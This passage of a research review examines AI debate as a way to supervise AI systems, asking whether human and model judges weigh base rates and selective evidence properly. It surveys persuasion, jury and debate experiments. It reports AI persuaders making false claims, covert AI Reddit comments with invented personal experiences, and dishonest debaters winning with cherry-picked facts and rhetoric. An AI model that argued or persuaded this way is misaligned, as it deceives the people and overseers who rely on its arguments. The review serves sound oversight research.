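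The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Listeners were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false. In the human conversations, persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who said they relied mainly on facts.

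These findings count against the idea that people respond only to stories, but they don't show that people give base rates enough weight. "The supplier's address was an empty office" and "2% of transactions are fraudulent" are both checkable claims. Listeners may have been responding to how many facts they heard rather than how much each fact proved. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular listener, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

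If judges go by the number of arguments, base-rate arguments are at a disadvantage. In the audit, the dishonest debater has several facts to mention, while the honest debater may have only one figure. A debater making a selection argument has the same problem, and an AI opponent could also list more facts than any person would have time to write, all true and all chosen for one side.

A word limit would prevent either side from winning by volume alone. An opponent can also help, and these experiments had none, since each person talked to a single persuader, as in consultancy. But the experiments tested political opinions, which have no agreed right answer, and the effects faded. When the 2026 researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

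### Anecdotes in covert AI comments

AI systems also use anecdotes when allowed to. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and a language model compared them and chose one to publish. This is a little like debate training with a model judge, because a model selects which replies are used.

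In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used another language model to look for known reasoning errors in 1,532 of the comments, and two people checked a sample of its decisions. In 44% of these comments, the model found a vivid or memorable case used in place of evidence of how common something is, and in 20% it found a general conclusion drawn from a few cases. Many comments combined anecdotes with other evidence, since 75% of all comments cited an outside source such as a study or a law and 65% appealed to personal experience, which the language models had to invent.

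The model found base-rate neglect in only 22 comments (1.4%), partly because Jaidka and Ahmed counted it only if a base rate was available in the context and the comment left it out or played it down. People arguing on a forum seldom supply a base rate. In a debate, an honest debater would give the judge one, so the same habit of arguing from cases could count as base-rate neglect much more often.

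Jaidka and Ahmed studied what the comments contained but did not test which features changed readers' minds. The AI systems may have used anecdotes because they persuaded people, because the model choosing between replies tended to pick them, or because anecdotes are common in the arguments that language models learn from.

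## Statistical arguments before groups, juries and professional judges

In most of the persuasion studies, each reader considered a message alone. People in discussion groups and courtrooms argue about the evidence before anyone decides, which is closer to debate. Research on these settings seems mixed. A correct argument for a surprising answer often persuades people who had the wrong one, but discussing a base-rate problem in a group can make people neglect the base rate even more.

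### How good arguments spread

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, used problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Participants have to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

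The researchers gave this problem to 215 people online, then showed each one short argument against their answer, written by an earlier participant. Of the 166 who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right one, and 62 of those could explain why it was right. None of the 19 who had understood the problem at the start changed their minds.

A follow-up resembled a one-round debate because everyone read an argument for each side. Of the 50 people who had been wrong, 21 switched to the right answer, and all five who had been right kept their answer. In another version, the researchers changed the question so that "cannot be determined" was correct, and used the same argument to support "yes". Only one of 26 people was persuaded, so the argument had persuaded people by its logic and not its wording.

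More than half of the readers kept their wrong answer after reading a single written argument. Conversation was more effective. When 98 Swiss students worked on the problem alone and then in groups of three to five, the share of correct answers rose from 22% to 63% among the 87 students analysed. All 11 groups that had at least one member who already understood the problem adopted the right answer. In five of them, one person convinced peers who had all agreed on the same wrong answer.

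*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier) found that a counterintuitive answer also spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (Mercier, Trouche and colleagues) found that people, even specialists, underestimated how well groups would do on a logic puzzle.

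These results are encouraging for debate, but the people defending wrong answers in these groups were sincere. They had no training in persuasion and could change sides, which a dishonest debater can't do. Discussion helps when people disagree but have common incentives, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, but the two sides in a debate have opposed incentives.

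Trouche and colleagues also found a problem on which groups adopted the correct answer less often. French ten-year-olds had to work out a stamp collector's profit from a series of purchases and sales. In 13 groups, at least one child had found the right answer alone, but only eight of those groups adopted it. The most confident children often prevailed even when they were wrong.

In one group of Swiss students, a member had the right answer to the marriage problem, but the group rejected it. The researchers excluded this group from their analysis. The group understood the logic but objected that "married" and "not married" don't cover everyone, since widowers and people in civil unions may be neither. A valid argument may not settle a question when listeners can dispute a premise, and people often dispute whether a base rate is relevant.

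### Base rates in groups

*Individual versus group use of base-rate and individuating information* (Argote, Seabright and Dyer, 1986) compared how groups and individuals combine a base rate with case evidence, and found that groups relied more on the case evidence. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (*Bias in Judgment*, 1996) reviewed this study and two similar ones, and warned that the studies don't directly show that groups use base rates less. If the case evidence was informative, the groups may have made better use of it. In a 1990 study by Argote and two other researchers, groups used the base rate more than individuals did when the case evidence was uninformative, but there was no reliable difference when it was informative.

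*Accentuation of information processes and biases in group judgments* (Hinsz, Tindale and Nagao, 2008) found that groups exaggerated whatever individuals tended to do, which may explain the mixed results. On problems where individuals neglected the base rate, groups neglected it more. When the case evidence came from an inaccurate source, individuals neglected that evidence instead, and groups neglected it even more, letting the base rate dominate.

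Majority voting would produce this pattern. Suppose 40% of people solve a base-rate problem correctly on their own, and we form groups of five at random. If each group adopts its majority's answer, only 32% of groups will be right. If 60% of people solve the problem alone, 68% of groups will be right. But if one person who understands the problem can always convince the others, as in Trouche and colleagues' 11 groups, 92% of groups will be right even when only 40% of individuals are.

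Groups can also exaggerate the effect of a good story. Earlier research found that people were more likely to choose a guilty verdict when the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events than when the same evidence came in another order. In *Accentuation of Bias in Jury Decision-Making*, 66 three-person mock juries discussed a case presented in one of these two ways, and the discussion widened the difference. A group of judges may therefore give a dishonest debater with a well-ordered story a larger advantage than a single judge would.

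The results of Hinsz and colleagues give the honest debater in the audit another reason to attack the alarm's accuracy. If a group comes to see the alarm as unreliable, its members may push each other to rely more on the base rate. However, the alarm is informative, and a group that ignored it completely would misjudge cases where the flagged payment probably was fraudulent.

### Can a debater demonstrate that a base rate matters?

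Whether a base-rate argument spreads through a group like the solution to the marriage problem depends on whether a debater can demonstrate that it is right. Kerr and colleagues list three conditions for this: a theory of the correct answer exists, group members know the theory, and they accept it as valid once someone states it. The marriage problem meets all three, since everyone can follow the two cases. For base rates, the theory is Bayes' rule, which most people don't know and may not accept when they hear it.

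Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, describe a direct test of whether people accept the Bayesian answer when it is explained to them. They gave students the cab problem and a similar problem about an AIDS test. In the AIDS problem, one person in 1,000 has AIDS, the test detects every case, and it also gives a positive result for 5% of people without the disease. About one in 51 people who test positive has AIDS, or just under 2%. After answering, the students read an explanation of the Bayesian answer. Their answers did not move strongly towards it on either problem.

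Trouche and colleagues add that the students in these experiments read an argument for each answer, and that on base-rate problems the correct argument was no more convincing than the incorrect one. This test is very close to a debate about a base rate, and the honest side gained little by arguing. In their own two-sided version of the marriage problem, by contrast, 42% of those who had first answered wrongly switched to the right answer.

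Trouche and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the subject. They point out that experts have argued for decades about the right answers to some base-rate problems, and that we can't expect untrained people to discover Bayes' theorem for themselves. But someone had explained the Bayesian answer to the students. They may have followed the explanation without seeing why the base rate should affect a particular case.

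Another of Stanovich and West's tasks supports this interpretation, because it required no calculation. Students imagined they were doctors and chose which facts they would need to determine whether a patient with a red rash had a disease called Digirosa. Nearly all (96%) wanted to know how many people with Digirosa have a rash, and 54% wanted to know how many people without it have one. Only 42% thought they needed to know how common the disease was.

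Choosing judges with higher cognitive ability may not solve the problem. In Stanovich and West's AIDS problem, students who answered above 90% had higher cognitive ability scores than those who answered below 10%, and the cab problem produced a similar pattern. But the abler students made more use of statistics when these had an obvious causal connection to the outcome. Stanovich and West suspect that many of the students with low answers to the AIDS problem hadn't used Bayesian reasoning, since they made the least use of statistics on the causal problems.

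A debater can therefore demonstrate only part of a base-rate argument. Anyone who accepts the audit can check by counting that 49 of the 67 flagged payments were honest, but listeners can still disagree about whether the count is relevant, that is, whether the judge should treat the disputed payment as typical of those 67. Stanovich and West's problems used percentages, and their students read a fixed explanation with no one to answer objections. A debater who uses counts and replies to the judge's doubts might do better, as members of a group did in conversation, but these experiments didn't test that.

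### A test of sitting judges

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, studied 167 US federal magistrate judges. One problem was based on an old English case in which a barrel fell from a warehouse and injured a passer-by. In the judges' version, workers secured one barrel in 1,000 negligently. A negligently secured barrel had a 90% chance of breaking loose, and a safely secured one had a 1% chance. The judges estimated the probability that negligence had caused the accident.

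Out of 100,000 barrels, workers would secure 100 negligently, and 90 of these would break loose. Of the other 99,900, 999 would break loose. So negligence would cause 90 of the 1,089 accidents, or 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25%. Another 40% or so chose 76 to 100%, as if the 90% figure were the answer.

Guthrie and colleagues considered this a good result, since fewer than 20% of doctors had solved a nearly identical medical problem. But the judges only had to choose one of four ranges, so a quarter of them would have been right by guessing. A judge who weighed the accident correctly needed a prior weight above 0.81 to choose the right range, but only above 0.65 to conclude that negligence was unlikely, which is all a yes-or-no debate about the cause would require.

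The judges received no arguments, so these results describe how experienced decision makers reason before a debate. They suggest that a career spent weighing evidence doesn't remove base-rate neglect.

### How lawyers can mislead with a true statistic

Lawyers can lead jurors to give a statistic too much weight or too little. Suppose an attacker left blood of a type that 1% of people have, and the defendant has that type. A prosecutor may argue that the defendant therefore has only a 1% chance of being innocent. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. The defence may reply that 10,000 people in a city of a million have this blood type, so the match proves nothing. This is the defence attorney's fallacy, which ignores that the match rules out 99% of the other suspects.

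The right answer depends on the other evidence. If that evidence gave a 10% chance of guilt, the match multiplies the odds by 100, from 1:9 to 100:9, and the chance of guilt becomes 92%. The prosecutor's answer of 99% is then a little too high, and the defence's answer, which stays at 10%, is far too low. But if the defendant was one of 10,000 equally likely suspects, the match raises the chance of guilt to only about 1%, and the prosecutor's answer is far too high.

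William Thompson and Edward Schumann tested both fallacies on students in 1987. When they stated the statistic as the chance that an innocent person would match, more students made errors that favoured the prosecution. When they stated it as the percentage of the population that would match, more made errors that favoured the defence. In a second experiment, students read both fallacious arguments, and most failed to detect the error in at least one of them. Overall, the students gave the match less weight than Bayes' rule implies, although those who accepted the prosecutor's argument gave it too much.

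Group discussion may not correct such errors. Kerr and colleagues list a 1989 study by the same two researchers in which lawyers' spurious arguments influenced groups more than individuals. But neither argument in the 1987 experiment was correct, whereas in a debate an honest debater could point out a fallacy and explain the right calculation.

People who accept the prosecutor's argument give too much weight to the blood type's frequency and neglect the chance of guilt before the match, so they don't undervalue all statistics. The psychologist Clark McCauley argued in 1996 that, for someone who follows Bayes' rule, a base rate differs from case evidence only in coming first. The blood type's frequency is as abstract as any base rate, but jurors can use it to judge how strong a particular piece of case evidence is, and a prosecutor can make it sound like a direct measure of guilt.

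### Reluctance to decide on statistics alone

People sometimes believe a statistic and still refuse to base a verdict on it. In experiments that Gary Wells published in 1992, students and experienced trial judges considered whether a bus company was liable for an accident. In one version, the only evidence identifying the company was that its buses made up 80% of the bus traffic on the road. In another, a witness who was right 80% of the time identified one of the company's buses. Participants thought the company was about equally likely to be responsible in both versions, but were much less willing to hold it liable when the only evidence was its share of the traffic.

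The participants' probabilities reflected the statistic, and they had no competing case evidence, so this is not base-rate neglect. They were reluctant to act on those probabilities. Wells suggested that people want evidence that depends on what happened. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have said so, but the first company would still have had 80% of the traffic.

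A judge in an AI debate could show the same reluctance. Someone might agree that a flagged payment is 73% likely to be honest, yet feel that the honest debater hasn't proved anything about this payment and vote for the side that discussed it. Asking the judge for a probability would reveal this mismatch, but asking who proved their case would make the problem worse. An honest debater with only a base rate may be unable to prove an answer, even when the base rate makes it much more likely.

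### Which group does the case belong to?

Some reluctance to use a base rate is reasonable, because every case belongs to many groups, which philosophers call reference classes, and their rates differ. The cab problem gives each company's share of all the cabs in the city. The relevant figure might instead be its share of the cabs in the neighbourhood of the accident, on the road at night, or involved in accidents, and the problem gives none of these.

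In the audit, the choice of reference class can change the verdict. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 transactions were payments to new suppliers, and 12 of these were fraudulent. The other 800 transactions included the remaining eight frauds. The alarm is equally accurate for both groups, with a likelihood ratio of 18. The probabilities are then:

| Reference class | Fraud rate | Chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent |
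|---|---|---|
| All transactions | 2% | 27% |
| Payments to new suppliers | 6% | 53% |
| All other payments | 1% | 15% |

If the disputed payment went to a new supplier, a judge who uses the rate for all transactions will reach the wrong verdict. The honest debater's original argument would then deserve less weight than it seemed to, even though its arithmetic is correct.

A narrower class isn't always better. The opponent could narrow the class further to payments that one manager made to new suppliers in March, of which there might be only three. If one was fraudulent, the rate would be 33%, but three payments are too few for a reliable estimate. A debater could also search many possible classes and present the one whose rate best supports their case. The judge would then need a selection argument to see what was wrong with the base-rate argument.

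The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, a reply to Koehler's review of base-rate research, distinguished between being permitted to set a probability equal to a base rate and being required to. He also said that a person may reasonably have no single precise probability. Stanovich and West group Levi with critics who reject the standard answers to base-rate problems because most people don't give them. Okasha (2001), in *Bayes, Levi, and the taxicabs*, replied that Stanovich and West had misunderstood Levi's reasons for rejecting those answers, which were not simply an attempt to defend what people do.

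*Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996) argues that base-rate neglect depends on experiments in which someone has already labelled one item the base rate and another the case evidence. The commentary argues that information in real settings may not divide so neatly, so the error may be undefined there. This objection goes too far for the audit, where the counts determine the answer once the reference class is settled. But in a debate about whether a new drug is safe, or whether an AI system has a hidden goal, the debaters may disagree about which earlier drugs or systems are comparable, and the judge may have no agreed figure to neglect.

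### Does a verdict need evidence about the individual?

Courts have further reasons to reject bare statistics. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Each spectator is slightly more likely than not to have entered without paying, so a court that relied on this alone could make all 1,000 pay, including the 499 who already had. Many people think this would be unjust to those 499, because the court would have no evidence about anything they did.

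Relying on such evidence could also encourage bad behaviour. If courts always blamed the company with 80% of the traffic, it would pay for its competitors' accidents as well as its own, and the competitors would have less reason to drive carefully.

The objection about justice doesn't apply to a debate that only asks which of two answers is true. Nobody has to pay damages when a judge decides that a payment was probably honest, and refusing to use the base rate makes more verdicts wrong. In training, those wrong verdicts would reward the debater with the irrelevant story. The judge can still say that the answer is uncertain, but uncertainty is no reason to favour the less probable side.

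When a debate decides what happens to someone, statistics alone may not be enough. If a company will dismiss a manager whenever a judge finds that a payment was fraudulent, it may reasonably demand evidence about that manager, even where statistics make fraud quite likely. This is a reason to be cautious about dismissal, but it doesn't justify changing the estimate of what happened. The company could use the debate to estimate the probability of fraud, then apply a separate rule about what evidence a dismissal requires.

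A similar worry about incentives applies to training. If judges decided every debate by the base rate alone, a debater assigned the less common answer would never gain by finding good case evidence, even when that answer was true. Judges who follow Bayes' rule avoid this problem, because strong enough case evidence will outweigh any base rate short of certainty.

The reference-class objection applies fully to factual debates, because using the wrong class makes verdicts less accurate. The right class can even depend on how cases are selected for debate. If the company sends only its most suspicious flagged payments to a judge, the fraud rate among debated payments will be higher than the 27% among all flagged payments, and a judge who suspects this is right to discount the honest debater's figure. But anyone who raises the objection has to identify a better class, or at least give a reason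 to think that the case differs from the others in a way that affects the answer. Saying only that every payment is unique gives the judge no reason to prefer either side.

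## AI debate experiments with human judges

Researchers have also tested debate, first with human debaters and later with AI systems. In most of these experiments, human judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. But the judges mostly had to decide what happened in a story or whether a factual claim was true. A single good fact could often settle these questions, so base-rate and selection arguments had little chance to affect their decisions.

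### Early debates and hidden texts

In 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI described debates about physics questions, with people playing every role. Some dishonest debaters made long arguments with a flaw that the honest debater could not find. The honest debater can still make the base-rate argument that long arguments usually contain a mistake. Suppose each of 50 steps has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. A judge who checks a few steps will probably find no mistake, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong. However, the base-rate argument works just as well against a long argument that is correct.

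Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested much shorter debates in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Reading one written argument for each of two answers did not make people more accurate, and adding a second round of arguments in a later experiment didn't help either.

Debate helped judges when debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help.

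Judges in these two experiments could decide many disputes by comparing quotations, so nobody needed to argue about how common something was. Selection mattered because each debater could quote the passages that suited its side, but the opponent could reply by quoting what had been left out. The results support the idea that competition reveals omitted facts when debaters can show them.

### Judges with opposed beliefs

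A judge with a strong opinion may resist a correct argument of any kind. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. In the debates, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true, citing sources, and the judge could question either copy. In the consultancies, a single copy argued for an answer that was correct half the time.

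The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate, but consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63% to 56% and raised sceptics' accuracy from 59% to 64%. These sessions involved only 68 people in total, so the results are less certain than the number of sessions suggests.

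Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than if they had always answered 50%, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse.

Among Rahman and colleagues' judges who began with a wrong answer, 62% of those with low confidence switched to the right one after a debate, but only 33% of those with high confidence did. These results suggest that it is hard to change a confident judge's mind. The honest debater in the audit may have to do so, since a judge who ignores the base rate is 95% sure of fraud. However, the experiment concerned opinions that judges already held, whereas a debater who cites a base rate is usually telling the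 judge something new. The same judge could cling to an opinion and neglect a base rate.

These averages combine claims that may rest on very different evidence. They don't show whether statistics, individual studies, or just the debaters' fluency persuaded the judges.

Judges can also trust an AI system too much. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues (2026) studied people evaluating answers from a model they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one study, arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In another, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching online, even wrong ones. The researchers also reanalysed earlier, more optimistic results and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

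A model's track record is a base rate, which helps explain how arguments can improve some verdicts without improving average accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions. A judge who always accepts its answer will be right 80% of the time. If arguments for both sides lead the judge to reject 10 of the 20 wrong answers but also 10 of the 80 right ones, the judge will still be right 80% of the time. Recchia and colleagues' participants had only a rough description of the track record, so it is hard to say how much weight they should have given it.

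### Protecting right answers and correcting wrong ones

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological achievements, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Judges first said whether they thought the achievement was real. They then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. In one case, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded research into such flights and then decided they were not viable. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words.

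Among the 92 people who judged debates alone and answered the same question before and after, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The groups are hard to compare because they started ten points apart, and the debate group's nine-point lead at the end could easily be chance in groups of this size. The debate judges' final score, 53 right out of 92, is not clearly better than chance either. They weren't guessing, however, because only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer gave it up.

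The counts below show how many judges changed their answers. We calculated them from the percentages that the two research teams published.

| Experiment | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
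| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |

In both experiments, debate did better than consultancy because judges who began with the right answer kept it more often. Judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it no more often in debate, even though the consultant argued for the wrong side half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, 75% of judges who began wrong switched to the right answer when the consultant argued for it, compared with only 45% in debates. An opposing debater helps the judge resist arguments for the wrong answer, but also gives the judge reasons to reject the right one.

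The relevant column in the audit depends on what the judge learns first. A judge who knows that fraud is rare before hearing about the payment starts with the right answer, and debate may help them keep it. A judge who has already heard about the alarm and the empty office probably starts with the wrong answer, and in both experiments more than half of such judges were still wrong after the debate.

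Carro and colleagues' questions also differ from base-rate questions in that a single example can prove the true answer. In all ten topics, the true general statement is that people have achieved something or are making progress towards it, and the false one denies this. In one debate shown in the paper, the honest debater cites Concorde, a supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976, and the opponent replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. If Concorde flew passengers, supersonic airliners existed, however many other projects failed. In the audit, by contrast, one fraudulent payment is almost no evidence about whether most flagged payments are fraudulent. People who generalise too readily from single examples could therefore do well in this experiment and badly in the audit.

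The optimistic answer was always correct, so the experiment can't show whether debate produced the gain by helping people find the right answer or by making them readier to believe in new technology. An honest debater with a base-rate or selection argument is often on the sceptical side, arguing that an alarming case is probably nothing or that an impressive record proves little. Repeating the experiment with some supposed achievements that had never happened would test whether debate also helps when the sceptical side is right.

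### Panels of human judges

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether several judges would do better than one. They sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. Group members never discussed their votes. By majority vote, the groups were right in 43.1% of cases before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, weighting therefore increased the number of correct groups by only two, from 45 to 47 out of 72.

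The average combines groups with very different results. When most members started with the correct general belief, 83% of majority votes were right after the debate. When most started with the false belief, only 42% were right, up from 19%. If most people give base rates too little weight, the majority of a panel will often make the same mistake.

Weighting verdicts by confidence has the same weakness. In this study, judges were right in 61% of all the verdicts the researchers examined and in 74% of those where they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. But a judge who ignores the base rate in the audit is wrong and nearly certain, so weighting by confidence would give that error more weight. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, by contrast, judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

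Discussion did not help judges much either. In another of Carro and colleagues' experiments, 127 judges read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A further 105 people each discussed a debate with two language models, and the small gain could have been due to chance.

This seems to contradict the finding that groups solved the marriage problem by talking. The difference may be that anyone can check the logic of the marriage problem, while these judges could not check what the American government decided in the 1970s. A base-rate argument falls in between, because listeners can check the count but may still dispute its relevance.

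### Giving the same technique to both sides

Also in October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether judges respond to rhetoric as well as evidence. Each of their 369 participants read one AI debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. Participants never saw the story and could not ask questions, and they earned a bonus for the right answer.

In most debates, one debater used one of four techniques: returning repeatedly to a single fact from its opening account, speaking at greater length, using professional-sounding jargon or relying on a logical fallacy. Liu and colleagues used a crossed design, in which the debater accusing the real culprit used each technique in some debates and the debater accusing an innocent person used it in others. This let them test whether the techniques help anyone who uses them or only make false accusations more convincing. Four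 stories, four techniques, two sides and two versions of each made 64 manipulated debates, and each story also had one plain debate.

The average effect can be calculated as half the difference between two percentages:

shift = ½ × (share choosing side A when A uses a technique − share choosing side A when B does)

Judges chose side A 66.9% of the time when A used a technique and 49.7% when B did, so the techniques moved verdicts by half the difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A general preference for side A would raise both percentages and largely cancel out.

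The plain debates complicate this result, because 71% of their judges chose side A, slightly more than when A used a technique. If that figure is accurate, the techniques helped only side B. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so the true figure could easily be ten points lower or higher.

None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for greater length, each based on about 75 judges of manipulated debates. Some of the effect of length may have been reasonable, because the longer speeches also added an argument with more facts from the story.

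Judges did poorly with or without the techniques, identifying the culprit in about 52% of all debates and 51% of debates without them. The experiment had no comparison group that judged without reading a debate, so we can't tell whether the debates helped.

### Screening and silent opponents

Liu and colleagues screened the manipulated debates by showing each one to six language models and comparing their verdicts with those on the plain debate. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Treating the 8.6 points as the effect of rhetoric in general would therefore be selection neglect. However, training would also select for winning arguments, so screened debates may represent trained debaters better than unscreened ones would. Luck in the screening can't have inflated the result,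 because the human participants had no role in choosing the debates.

The opponents had almost no chance to expose a technique, because the researchers created each manipulated debate by rewriting only one side's speeches and keeping the other side's from the plain version. If a debater drew a sweeping conclusion from one incident, for example, the opponent did not mention it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of rhetoric when nobody objects to it, and a real opponent might reduce that effect.

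Some results suggest that objections would help. After giving their verdict, participants said which side had seemed more biased. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using a technique had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who judged a manipulated debate. But people may also call a side biased because they have already rejected it. About half of those who judged plain debates also reported noticing bias.

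The experiment was unsuited to testing base-rate arguments. None of the four stories contains a figure that could serve as a base rate, and the rules did not allow outside evidence, so an honest debater who knew a relevant base rate could not have told the judge. Selection arguments would have been useful, since both sides opened with facts chosen to suit them, but the speech plans did not call for any.

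One of the seven fallacies, hasty generalisation, means drawing a broad conclusion from limited or selective evidence, for example by treating a single outburst as proof of a person's character. A judge who falls for it makes a mistake much like selection neglect. But Liu and colleagues, who tested 76 judges, combined all seven fallacies in one category, so there is no separate result for hasty generalisation.

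The judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and only 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, which would be the opposite of the bead experiments, where later evidence counted for more. However, the accuser always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could also explain the gap. One of the stories in which the accuser spoke second was easy for people who read the original on a mystery website, where 1,161 voted the culprit guilty and 156 innocent. Only about half the debate judges got it right, which suggests that something about the debate, possibly the order, made the story harder. Researchers would need to run each story in both orders to find out whether order caused the gap.

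### When concrete evidence was a good guide

A finding by Liu and colleagues seems to count against the worry that concrete details mislead judges. They analysed explanations from 242 participants. Of the 56 who had relied mainly on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of the other 186, who cited things such as opportunity, behaviour or motive.

Much of this difference depends on which story people judged:

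| Story | Relied on physical evidence | Relied on something else |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 12 of 19 right (63%) | 31 of 41 right (76%) |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | 29 of 34 right (85%) | 4 of 16 right (25%) |
| The two other stories | 2 of 3 right (67%) | 51 of 129 right (40%) |

People hardly ever cited physical evidence in the two hardest stories. If everyone had matched the average accuracy for their story, about 67% of those who relied on physical evidence would have been right, compared with about 49% of the others. Story differences alone could account for more than half of the gap. This is also a base-rate argument, because we need to know how often people got each story right before we can say how much the physical evidence helped.

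The rest of the gap comes almost entirely from *The Diamond Necklace*, in which a necklace disappears from a bedroom during a dinner party. Fiona, the culprit, wore pointed heels that dented the carpet. The innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Both details are concrete, but the heels are better evidence. Heel marks in the bedroom would be far more likely if Fiona had gone in than if the colonel had, so they have a high likelihood ratio. Large pockets show only that the colonel could have hidden a necklace. Only 2 of the 13 people who relied on opportunity were right, and many of the 13 had focused on the pockets.

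So concreteness did not reliably separate good evidence from bad, even in the story where physical evidence helped most. In the audit, the empty office is as concrete as the heel marks, but it relates to a different payment and has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges might do better if directed to certain kinds of evidence. An instruction to look for physical evidence would have helped in *The Diamond Necklace*, but in the audit it could lead judges to the dishonest debater's story. Relying on physical evidence also did not protect judges from rhetoric, since 31 of the 45 people who relied on it in manipulated debates chose the side using the technique.

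### Changing only the base rate

Liu and colleagues' method of changing one part of a debate while keeping the rest fixed would suit a test of base-rate arguments. Researchers could run two versions of the audit debate with the same alarm and the same story about an empty office, but with 20 of the 1,000 transactions fraudulent in the first and 200 in the second. The chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent rises from 27% to 82%, so the right verdict changes.

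Judges who ignore the base rate would vote for fraud in both versions. They would always be wrong in the first and right in the second, so their average accuracy of 50% would look like guessing. A better measure is how much more often judges vote for fraud in the second version than in the first. Comparing judges who only read the base rate with judges who also hear a debater argue from it would show how much the argument adds.

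A test of selection arguments could keep the five successful software trials and vary only how many trials the debater chose from. Judges who neglect selection would be just as sure of the answer with 100 trials as with 5. In some debates, the opponent could explain why the number matters, and in others, reply with five failed trials. Comparing these debates would test whether judges respond to the explanation or only to counterexamples.

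## AI debate experiments with models as judges

Debate training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so researchers usually have a language model judge the debates. A model trained to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed, would copy human errors. Most recent experiments instead use a general-purpose model, which makes errors learned in its own training. Some of these may also be human errors. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that language models copy human biases even from texts that describe them as biases. If so, psychologists' papers on base-rate neglect could make models more prone to it.

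### When a critic helps a weaker judge

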